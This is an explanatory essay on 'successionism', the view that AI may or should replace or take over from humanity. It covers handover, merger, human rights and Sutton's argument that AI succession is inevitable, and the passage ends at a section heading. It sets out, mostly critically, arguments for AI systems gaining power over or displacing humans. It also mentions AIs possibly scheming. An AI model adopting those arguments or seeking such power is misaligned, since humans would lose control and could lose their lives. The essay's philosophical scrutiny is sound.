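# Human Uniqueness, AI as Humanity's Successor, and Human Rights

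## What does it mean to say that humans are not special, or that AI should succeed us?

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans have a moral standing that no other kind of being shares or could share. Many religions teach some version of it, and everyday morality mostly takes it for granted. Philosophers have attacked it for decades, usually on behalf of animals. More recently, as artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, some researchers and writers have concluded from rejecting it that AI could take humanity's place, and that this would be no loss, or even a gain. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who fears that outcome, named the idea "successionism" in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Some critics say such views rest on moral nihilism, the belief that nothing is right or wrong, good or bad. Others say these views lead people to disregard human rights and welfare.

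People on both sides tend to treat several different claims as one. "Humans are not special" has at least three meanings, and many people who seem to say "AI should succeed us" mean something much weaker.

### Three senses of "not special"

The mildest meaning is that no trait is unique to humans. Some other being has, or could have, language, planning, tool use or any other trait people point to. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, gives the engineering version, arguing that telescopes already see farther than eyes, hydraulic machines push harder than hundreds of people, and no law of physics makes the human body the best possible physical form for intelligence. This is a factual claim that biologists and engineers could in principle settle.

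People who say that humans are not special often also claim that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* has no moral weight in itself. On this view, if hurting a human is worse than hurting an oyster, that is because of what humans can feel, understand and plan, and a non-human with the same capacities would count just as much.

The harshest meaning is that humans matter less than other beings could.

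These claims are easy to confuse. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. His answer, as excerpted from a Wall Street Journal essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, began with the remark that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but it is a point about species membership and doesn't address whether killing everyone would be acceptable.

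The claim about traits does not entail the claim about species, as the example of a family shows. Your sister probably has no trait that nobody else has. A stranger could be just as funny and just as kind, and most people would still think that you owe your sister more. *Why I am not a successionist* extends this reasoning to the species. It concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count, but still opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind. Whether such a preference is a reason or merely a bias (which philosophers call speciesism) is a separate dispute, and evidence that other animals share human traits, such as toolmaking in crows, cannot settle it.

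The claim that species has no moral weight also doesn't entail that humans matter less. Suppose a visitor from another planet feels pain as sharply as you do, loves her children and has plans for next year. If species has no moral weight, her interests count as much as yours, but not more. The conclusion that humans matter less requires a further premise, and there are two quite different ones that people could add.

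There are two arguments that humanity could matter less than AI. The first is that moral standing rises with some capacity, such as intelligence or depth of feeling, and that AI could have more of it. The second is about numbers. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people living in computer simulations, compared with the roughly 8 billion humans alive now. Even if each digital person counted for exactly as much as one human, humanity's share of the total would be close to nothing. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Someone who holds this view can therefore conclude that humanity matters less without believing that any individual human does, so a defence of equal worth will not change their mind.

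### Five claims about AI

The claims about AI also come in different strengths. Here they are in order of how much humans would give up if they acted on them:

1. AI could have moral status, meaning that its interests could count for their own sake.
2. AI will surpass humans in most or all of the abilities that matter.
3. AI may rule: it would be acceptable for AI systems to have the final say over society's decisions.
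4. AI may replace us: it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place, even if humans die out.
5. AI ought to replace us: standing in its way would be wrong.

"May" here means moral permission, rather than a chance that something happens.

Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the next. Moral status does not depend on ability, since a chess program that beats every human player is owed nothing, while a newborn baby who can do almost nothing has full moral status. One can also think that AI should make the big decisions purely because it would make them well, whether or not it feels anything. The only safe inference starts from the last claim on the list: if AI ought to replace us, then it is permissible for it to do so.

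The claim that AI will surpass us is also a prediction, unlike the permissions below it. Shapiro expects machines to beat humans at pretty much everything that matters, but denies that they will or should replace us. On his account, the case for replacement needs three further premises, that humanity is inferior, unworthy of preservation, and irredeemable. He calls the jump from "superior" to "must take over" a "non sequitur from hell". He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but his three premises aren't necessary to reach it. Someone who argues from 10^58 happy digital minds needs only the total view and a shortage of room.

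People who predict that AI will replace humanity often also approve of it. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects successful ideologies that favor AI succession to present the replacement of humanity as some mix of desirable, heroic and inevitable. A speaker who calls it inevitable may be offering a forecast, an excuse or a recommendation, so it is worth checking which.

### Successionism and handover

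Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, even if humans die out. It covers the last two claims on the list. The journalist Sigal Samuel gave the fullest popular definition in Vox in May 2026. She describes successionists as seeing AI as "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values (build them to share our aims). They want humanity to hand the world over to AI, even if human extinction is the result.

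The definition combines a prediction, a moral ranking, a transfer of power and a tolerance for human extinction. It does not include *wanting* people to die. Critch's original usage does not require a successionist to think that replacement is a duty, or even good, but does require them to foresee that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes, and to accept it.

*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, divides the idea another way. "Control successionism" is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs having experiences, could be as good as ours or better. The distinction is useful because humans could live long and pleasant lives in a world they do not steer.

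A world run that way results from a handover, in which AI systems get the final say over society's decisions while humans live on. Supporting a handover belongs with "AI may rule", and someone can support it while being horrified by extinction. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues for a handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions because he expects them to become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. He would not hand over to today's systems. Before most decisions change hands, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. He also wants them to have real ability at moral philosophy, stable preferences that still respond to good reasons, immense cognitive superiority, and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company.

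He compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. The comparison holds only if people can take the power back, as voters can at the next election. Adelstein discussed whether a handover should be reversible in an interview with Forethought, the research organisation that hosted him as a visiting scholar. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might choose to return control, and that societies should therefore maintain their human decision-making institutions in the meantime. The word "handover" covers both reversible and irreversible transfers of power, but an irreversible one is a much bigger commitment.

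Humans can also hand control to AIs without anyone announcing it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trusting AIs, in the sense that they *could* betray us, from letting them make the decisions. One example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote. An army of superintelligent AIs obeys a human oversight committee, so humans are formally in charge, but the AIs make nearly all the important decisions. In the other example, Kokotajlo gives an AI a goal for a piece of software, then presses a key to accept whatever it suggests unless the suggestion is obviously insane.

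### Merger, coexistence and Torres's objection

Merger is the proposal that humans join with machines, or become digital minds, instead of being displaced by them. It concerns what humans may turn themselves into, so it does not fit on the list above, which covers what AI may do to humans.

For Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, this is exactly what is wrong with the word "successionism". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that it draws all the attention to people who want separate AIs to displace us, "like an invasive species" on an island. Meanwhile a larger group in Silicon Valley wants "posthumans" to take over from our species, and wants those posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Many in that group dislike successionism. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, a term for views that favour the end of the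 biological human species, whether by displacement or by merger. (In a wider sense the word also covers people such as the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that humans should stop having children, and who has no successor in mind at all.)

Torres's examples are the heads of two leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that "we" will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", while warning of the risks.

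Torres describes a two-step agenda, in which people first create or become a posthuman species and then let that species replace humanity. Someone who wants only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. More generally, coexistence means a future in which humans and AI minds both live on and neither removes the other. It is compatible with AI having moral status, with AI surpassing us and even with a handover. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources, leaving no reason to keep them around. That may be a good argument, but it is a prediction about what merger would lead to, not evidence of whether Altman or Amodei wants humanity to go extinct. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species *should* die out.

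The complaint about vocabulary is stronger than the labelling of individuals, because the word "human" has the same problem. Torres's 2025 article points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On definitions like these, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* and take our place without causing human extinction, so two people can sign the same statement against human extinction and want opposite futures.

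It also matters what happens to people who refuse to merge. If everyone is free to refuse, and those who refuse go on living and having children, the merger is a form of coexistence. But if they are left to die out, it is hard to see how they would benefit from their replacements having once been human.

### Human rights, and three ways of being "against" them

Human rights are claims that every person has simply by being human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1948, includes the rights to life and liberty, to freedom from slavery and torture, and to take part in governing one's country. Its first article describes all human beings as "free and equal in dignity and rights". Dignity here means a worth that everyone has equally, so a Nobel laureate has no more of these rights than anyone else. Human rights also limit what may be done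 to one person to benefit others. A government may restrict some rights for serious reasons, such as by limiting travel in an epidemic, but it may not torture one person to make a million others slightly more comfortable.

Critics of successionism sometimes call it "anti-human-rights", and that phrase can describe three positions with little in common.

Moral nihilists have to deny that such rights exist, since they think nothing is wrong, but other people deny it too. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, dismissed natural rights as nonsense, but he spent his life campaigning for better laws and against cruelty.

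Alternatively, a person may accept the rights but deny that people hold them *as humans*. Perhaps we hold them because we are persons, with capacities such as self-awareness, reason and agency, in which case non-humans with those capacities would hold them too. This view makes it unclear whether newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same rights, since they may lack some of these capacities. It could also leave humans with little political power even if they all kept the vote. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving political rights to digital minds, and expects that they would eventually make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them.

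Finally, a person may accept that humans have rights but let a greater total good override them. Bentham's Bulldog reasons partly in this way about political voice. He argues that a handover could affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, so the harm of disenfranchising humans can hardly be large enough to rule it out. He proposes no killing, and would let humans keep the resources near Earth. Applying the same reasoning to the right to life would be far more alarming. But a person can believe that a world without humans would be better and still reject killing, and Torres finds that the vast majority of pro-extinctionists think it would be wrong to bring about extinction by killing people.

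The argument from "humans are not special" to "human rights do not bind" therefore needs several more premises, any of which could be false even if the others were true. It must show either that AI will replace us and that this makes replacement right, or that a world of AI minds would be so much better that it justifies removing us. It must also show that loyalty to our own species is a prejudice, and that human rights either depend on human exceptionalism or give way to a large enough gain in total value. The charges that successionists are nihilists or indifferent to other people are a separate matter, because they concern successionists' beliefs and behavior rather than whether their argument is sound.

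## Who has held that AI should succeed humanity, and how common is the view?

The idea that machines will succeed us is older than the computer, and one of the first people to set it out opposed it. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a famous novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied the theory, in a fairly serious tone, to clocks and steam engines. He pointed out that the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People keep improving machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect has done for us. He concluded that we are building our own successors as masters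 of the earth.

Butler thought the machines would keep us alive and look after us as we look after horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He suggested that humans might even be better off tame than wild. Although he predicted a handover without extinction, he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, and added that if such a war was already impossible, our servitude had begun. It's hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. But he predicted the handover in the letter without approving of it, so anyone who claims him as an ancestor of successionism can cite him only for the prediction.

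Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human-level intelligence to be common within fifty years. He argued that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that culture accounts for a growing share of what we pass on. Engineers, for example, learn to build bridges from other engineers rather than inheriting the skill through their DNA. Moravec thought that once machines could independently maintain and extend this knowledge, culture would no longer need human bodies. He described a future in which our artificial offspring have displaced the human race, and he wanted readers to take a parent's pride in it. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec explains that he is less alarmed than many people because he regards these machines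 as "ourselves in more potent form".

*Mind Children* also describes a way for humans to join the machines. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that works down through a patient's brain, replacing each layer with a computer simulation, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. The book thus includes both displacement and merger, which later writers would treat as rivals.

People still compare AI to humanity's children, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Children usually outlive their parents without causing their deaths. Most people who want heirs also want human ones, and a couple with a six-year-old daughter may not be consoled if a robotics lab builds a more powerful descendant. Andrew Critch, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, calls the attitude of seeing AI as humanity's child "AI parentism" and says he has met people who hold it.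 He objects that developing AI doesn't require sacrificing humanity.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the great political conflict of this century would be over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly beyond our own. The people he calls Cosmists want to build them, with almost religious feeling, and accept the risk that artilects will wipe us out. Terrans will fight to stop the Cosmists. Cyborgists hope to avoid the dilemma by becoming artilects themselves. De Garis expected Cosmists and Terrans to fight a war that would kill billions of people. He sided with the Cosmists, though he admitted he did so with reservations.

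De Garis did recognize that humans might object to being succeeded by AI. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, raises the same problem from the opposite side, criticizing people who look forward to an AI-run world for not thinking about how the transition would go when nearly everyone else opposes it. Torres is speculating about what might happen, and personally endorses only debate and persuasion.

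### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

According to a Business Insider article quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page accused his friend Elon Musk, at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, answered that yes, he was pro-human. Both men had the money to act on their views.

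Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him that name. He also testified that Page had predicted an AI utopia, and that he had worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*, from Courthouse News, quotes Musk's recollection of thinking "This is nuts" and describes him as monotone for most of the day and most animated when he talked about Page.

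Musk had a good reason to tell the story this way. His case rested on the claim that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity, and a story about a rival who did not mind humanity being replaced supported that claim. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours implying that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. But Musk is not the only source for the insult. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, took part in a conversation with Musk and Page and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), including the accusation of speciesism. Page does not seem to have given a public account.

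Page's actual beliefs are much less certain. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* and Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* both attribute to him the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free. Those words are Tegmark's summary of Page, and they don't specify who the outcome would be good for. Other accounts of his view are harsher. The Nation also describes Page as expecting many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until "the best would win". Garrison Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* says Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "sentimental nonsense".

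Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* goes further and counts Page among the powerful people who would like posthumans to replace our species. That's fair if all the second-hand reports are accurate. If only the report of the insult is accurate, Page thought Musk's preference for humans was a prejudice, but many people think that without wanting humans to go extinct.

### Worthy successors and mergers

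Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, campaigns for what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He held meetings on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025 and in New York that September. Wired reported that the first drew about a hundred guests to a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a description quoted by Tech Policy Press, attendees included people from top Western AI labs and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can).

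That reads like promotion, and even an accurate guest list wouldn't show who agreed with the view, since people also go to such parties to argue, to network, or because a friend invited them. The meetings do show that a person can now publicly advocate replacing humanity and fill a room with people from the industry. Other advocates include Richard Sutton; the effective accelerationists, who profess "no affinity for biological humans" on their website; and the philosopher Nick Land, who has long written about AI as something capitalism builds as it leaves humans behind.

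Sam Altman belongs to the merger strand. In a December 2017 blog post, "The Merge", he wrote that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought we could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, hands over control and then has nothing more to do.) He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it is better to be on one team. He had already told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it.

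On 1 May 2026 Altman tweeted that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. The Nation treats this as an attempt to calm people frightened by layoffs, and as a contradiction of his earlier writing. The contradiction is smaller than The Nation suggests, because in "The Merge" (2017) Altman wanted to avoid replacement and proposed merging with AI as the way to do so. Even if the merger would end our species anyway, as Torres thinks, "The Merge" does not argue for leaving the world to AI alone.

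Musk used the same metaphor before Altman. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 he used the metaphor again without expressing regret, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

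Torres collects reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought the mask had come off. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also recently suggested AI models have moral patienthood, or moral status. Ball's reading calls for some caution because OpenAI had been on the other side of Musk's lawsuit a few months earlier, but Marcus and Miller read the post the same way.

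Musk's post can also be read more mildly. He did not write that humans should die out, and he may have meant that *if* we turn out to be only a bootloader, sending intelligence to the stars would be a respectable thing to have done. On this reading, the post is a more cheerful version of the 2014 tweet. Nobody prominent seems to have defended this reading, and Musk does not appear to have explained what he meant.

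Taken literally, Musk's post does not fit his testimony in April, when he told the jury that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator*, and described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-chip company, as "AI-human symbiosis". Under the success condition in the post, humanity succeeds as soon as superintelligence reaches the stars, whether or not any people do. On the *Star Trek* view, a galaxy full of AI and empty of humans would be a failure. A person could want superintelligence to spread and also want humans or cyborgs to go with it, and the post is one sentence on social media that may have been careless.

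### How many people agree?

Nobody knows how common the view is, because nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI developers or the general public on whether AI should be allowed to take humanity's place. There is only one insider's guess, some surveys about a different question, and many confident assertions.

Critch guessed in October 2024 that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If he spoke to 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be thirty, so "many" suggests that the true share in his circle was nearer the upper end. But he doesn't give a tally, list his questions or explain how he came to talk to these colleagues.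 He has worked on AI risk for over a decade and puts the chance that we survive AI at about 15%, so people who enjoy discussing the end of humanity are presumably more likely to discuss it with him.

His category is also very wide. The causes of successionism he lists include misanthropy, romantic attachment to AI, and the belief that humanity is worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future. He also lists selfishness and short-sightedness, which he compares to those of tobacco and oil executives. His category would therefore include an engineer who knows that his product might kill everyone and wants the stock options anyway, even though that engineer does not believe that AI is our rightful heir.

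Critch also uses the range of 1–10% in a separate forecast, for the share of humanity he expects to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, would grow, while healthcare, farming and education would shrink. The tolerant minority would gain power until they too died. This is why a small percentage worries him so much. He argues that making AI obedient wouldn't help if some of the people it obeys don't care whether humanity survives.

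Surveys of AI researchers have better samples, but they don't ask whether AI should succeed humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who got that wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A researcher who answered 5% might dread that outcome or welcome it. Someone who would happily hand the future to a well-chosen AI successor might not count that as disempowerment.

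Responses to the same question also show the risk of generalizing from a self-selected group such as Critch's colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. Slightly different wording and advances in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but the paper also points to the audience's self-selection.

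*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of roughly 1,100 US adults. In it, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least a few people must have agreed with both. 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world today. These responses don't measure whether people would find extinction by AI acceptable, but the level of concern about AI safety makes it hard to believe that many would.

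*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, came closer to the moral question. The researchers surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British student populations. Participants thought people should prevent human extinction. They were then given three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The researchers asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was worse than the difference between the second and third. A philosopher who cares about all future generations would normally choose the latter, because extinction also prevents all later human lives. Only about 23% of the British participants did so in the basic version of the question.

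In another version of the experiment, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and the share who found complete extinction uniquely bad rose to about 47%. The share was higher still, about 77%, when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise go on to a long and wonderful future. These results suggest that many people object to the disappearance of humanity and not only to the killing, so they might not accept a peaceful succession in which nobody dies early. But no version mentioned an AI that would carry on after us, so the study doesn't show whether a successor would have softened the judgment.

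The Nation claims that in Silicon Valley "nearly everyone agrees" that the future will be digital and that the age of biological humans is ending. Torres claims that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want digital superintelligence to take over. Torres is probably right about the large majority, but neither article cites a poll. David A. Price named the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore discusses in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Price had been used to thinking of AI leaders and researchers as falling into two camps, and this group was not one of them. That suggests the group is either small or discreet.

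A proper survey would also have to decide how to count people like Scott Alexander, whom a single yes-or-no question could put on either side. Torres calls him a pro-extinctionist, but he wants to slow AI down until scientists have learned how to make it safe. In 2024 he wrote that he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if the AI didn't want to replace us by force, and that he would also want it to be conscious and curious. In October 2026 he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

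### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit argues that successionism turns up in AI companies in particular because it relieves the discomfort of building advanced AI. Most people who build it have heard the argument that it could escape human control, but they are building it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. It saddens them to expect machines to outdo everything they are proud of, and they dread catastrophe. They also want to be on the winning side of history and have always assumed that technology makes things better. Ideas that relieve discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves nearly all of this discomfort at once, because if AI is our worthy heir, the builder is a hero and there is nothing to grieve.

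Kulveit lists existing ideas that the view draws on: contempt for humans as "dumb apes", Moravec's talk of AIs as humanity's children, the moral prestige of campaigns against racism, and various claims to know where history is going. He thinks chatbots now help spread the view too, because some attract devoted users by claiming to be conscious, and users who believe them are more open to the idea of AI rights.

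This theory is plausible, but nobody has the figures to test it. It predicts that successionism should be more common among people closer to building AGI, and should spread as AGI approaches. Kulveit also concedes that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. An engineer can instead tell herself that it's better for the good guys to get there first, or that the risk is low. One commenter on his essay doubts that the tension is there to begin with, arguing that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness Kulveit describes because their faith in progress kept them from taking the dangers seriously.

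Another commenter objects to the whole approach, arguing that it is bad form to psychologise your opponents before answering their arguments. The commenter adds that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they also get to be heroes. Kulveit accepts part of the criticism and says he could have used several ideologies as examples.

The objection rests on a sound logical point, that where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. If a man's need for money convinces him that his house is worth a fortune, he may still be right. Kulveit doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix, separate from his account of why it spreads.

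His account does affect how much weight the believers' opinion should carry. If building AI gives people a motive to accept successionism whatever its merits, then even if Critch's upper figure is right and 10% of AI developers accept it, their agreement is very weak evidence that it is correct. The rest of us should be discounted too, because we have an obvious motive to conclude that humans should stay. Butler was on a sheep farm when he came up with the idea of machines succeeding humanity, so he had no guilt about an AI company to motivate him. People who want to know whether succession would be right have to look at the arguments.

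## Is replacement by AI inevitable, and would that make it right?

Richard Sutton has made the best-known case for succession. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. He gave a full account of his views in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He predicts that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, and he thinks we should feel good about it. He gives separate reasons for each claim.

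### The four steps

The prediction rests on four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

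Even if all four steps are true, they establish less than the word "succession" suggests. Sutton's successors are AIs or augmented humans, so humans merging with AI would fulfil his prediction. The steps also don't imply that anyone dies, since they could all be true in a world where AIs hold most of the power and eight billion people live on.

Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", which is justified only if each one is almost certain. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

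### Could governments agree to stop?

The first step is true today, but stopping AI would only require people to agree about AI, not about how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

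AI looks more like the second case. Industry found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and no country could dominate its rivals by secretly making the banned ones. A country that secretly built superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage, so a ban would depend on whether inspectors could catch violations. At present, inspectors could look for the vast data centres that the most capable systems need, and for the specialised chips inside them, which only a few companies can make.

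Sutton's own research could take that away. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the goal of Oak Lab, which Sutton co-founded, as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If that works, a government could easily hide a superintelligence. But nobody has built one yet, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to enforce now than later. Sutton's first step gives good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but it doesn't show that a ban is impossible.

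Sutton also campaigns against the kind of agreement that could prove him wrong. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a 2025 speech in Edmonton in which he criticised letters calling for a pause in AI development, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in Singapore that "we just have to resist the calls for centralised control". It's not obvious why anyone needs to resist people who want to stop AI if nothing can stop it.

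He answers that authorities trying to control AI might become authoritarian or disrupt everyone's lives, even if they failed to stop it. That fear is reasonable, but it is an argument that stopping AI would do too much harm. People can weigh that harm against the danger of going ahead, which they couldn't do if the outcome were inevitable.

### Will researchers get there, and will they keep going?

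Few AI researchers would deny that the second step will happen eventually. Sutton expects it later than many of his colleagues do. BetaKit reports that he has put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, and he told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would take several decades. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a dead end because they learn by imitating people's words rather than from the consequences of their own actions. According to Sequoia Capital, he thinks they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

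He thinks the biggest missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things without forgetting old ones. In May 2026 he said that the field had needed this for 40 years and still had no reliable version, although solutions were starting to take shape. Patel is more optimistic about LLMs. He noted that they had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why developers couldn't use them as a base and add learning from experience. They disagree about the route and the speed, but the step only requires researchers to succeed eventually.

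Recent history supports the third step. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The company then built AlphaZero, which, as Patel noted, would beat AlphaGo every time. Nobody at DeepMind seems to have thought human level was a natural place to stop, and a company selling AI lawyers would have no reason to stop there either. But the third step assumes that no one makes these companies stop, so it also relies on the first step.

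### Does intelligence bring power?

The fourth step is the hardest to assess. In its favour, humans run the planet even though chimpanzees are stronger. The main challenge to it came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who appeared on a panel with Sutton in Toronto in 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* quotes him as saying there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

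Agüera y Arcas's claim is less comforting than it sounds. Humans wiped out the dodo, the great auk and Steller's sea cow. Nobody set out to exterminate the dodo, but sailors ate some of the birds, and the animals they brought ate the eggs. The claim may be right if "exterminating" requires a plan, but humans can wipe out a species without one.

Better evidence against the fourth step comes from human society, where the smartest people are rarely in charge. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. Power also depends on money, allies, laws and physical access. This evidence has limits too, since the difference in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the difference Sutton expects between us and superintelligence.

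It also matters whether an AI has goals of its own. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but it owns nothing because it has no aims beyond winning the game. Sutton thinks having goals is the essence of intelligence, so his fourth step concerns agents with goals. People can decide whether to build such agents, and whether to let them own property or sign contracts. Sutton himself does not want every AI to have this freedom, and in Toronto he made an exception for self-driving cars.

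The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's hopes for cooperation. According to the Chinese newspaper Xinmin (2025), he argued in Shanghai that an economy works best when everyone has different goals and abilities, and that agents with different goals can likewise cooperate to everyone's benefit. But people usually cooperate because each has something the other needs. If AIs become better than us at everything and all the resources flow to them, it isn't clear what we would have left to offer. Sutton also agreed with Agüera y Arcas about the historical record and said he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance. That would be welcome, but his fourth step gives us no reason to expect it.

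So the prediction is plausible but far from certain. According to Rifat, the Toronto panel agreed that technological progress only *appears* inevitable, and that culture and individual decisions can change its course. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will inevitably succeed humanity.

### Why Sutton thinks we should welcome it

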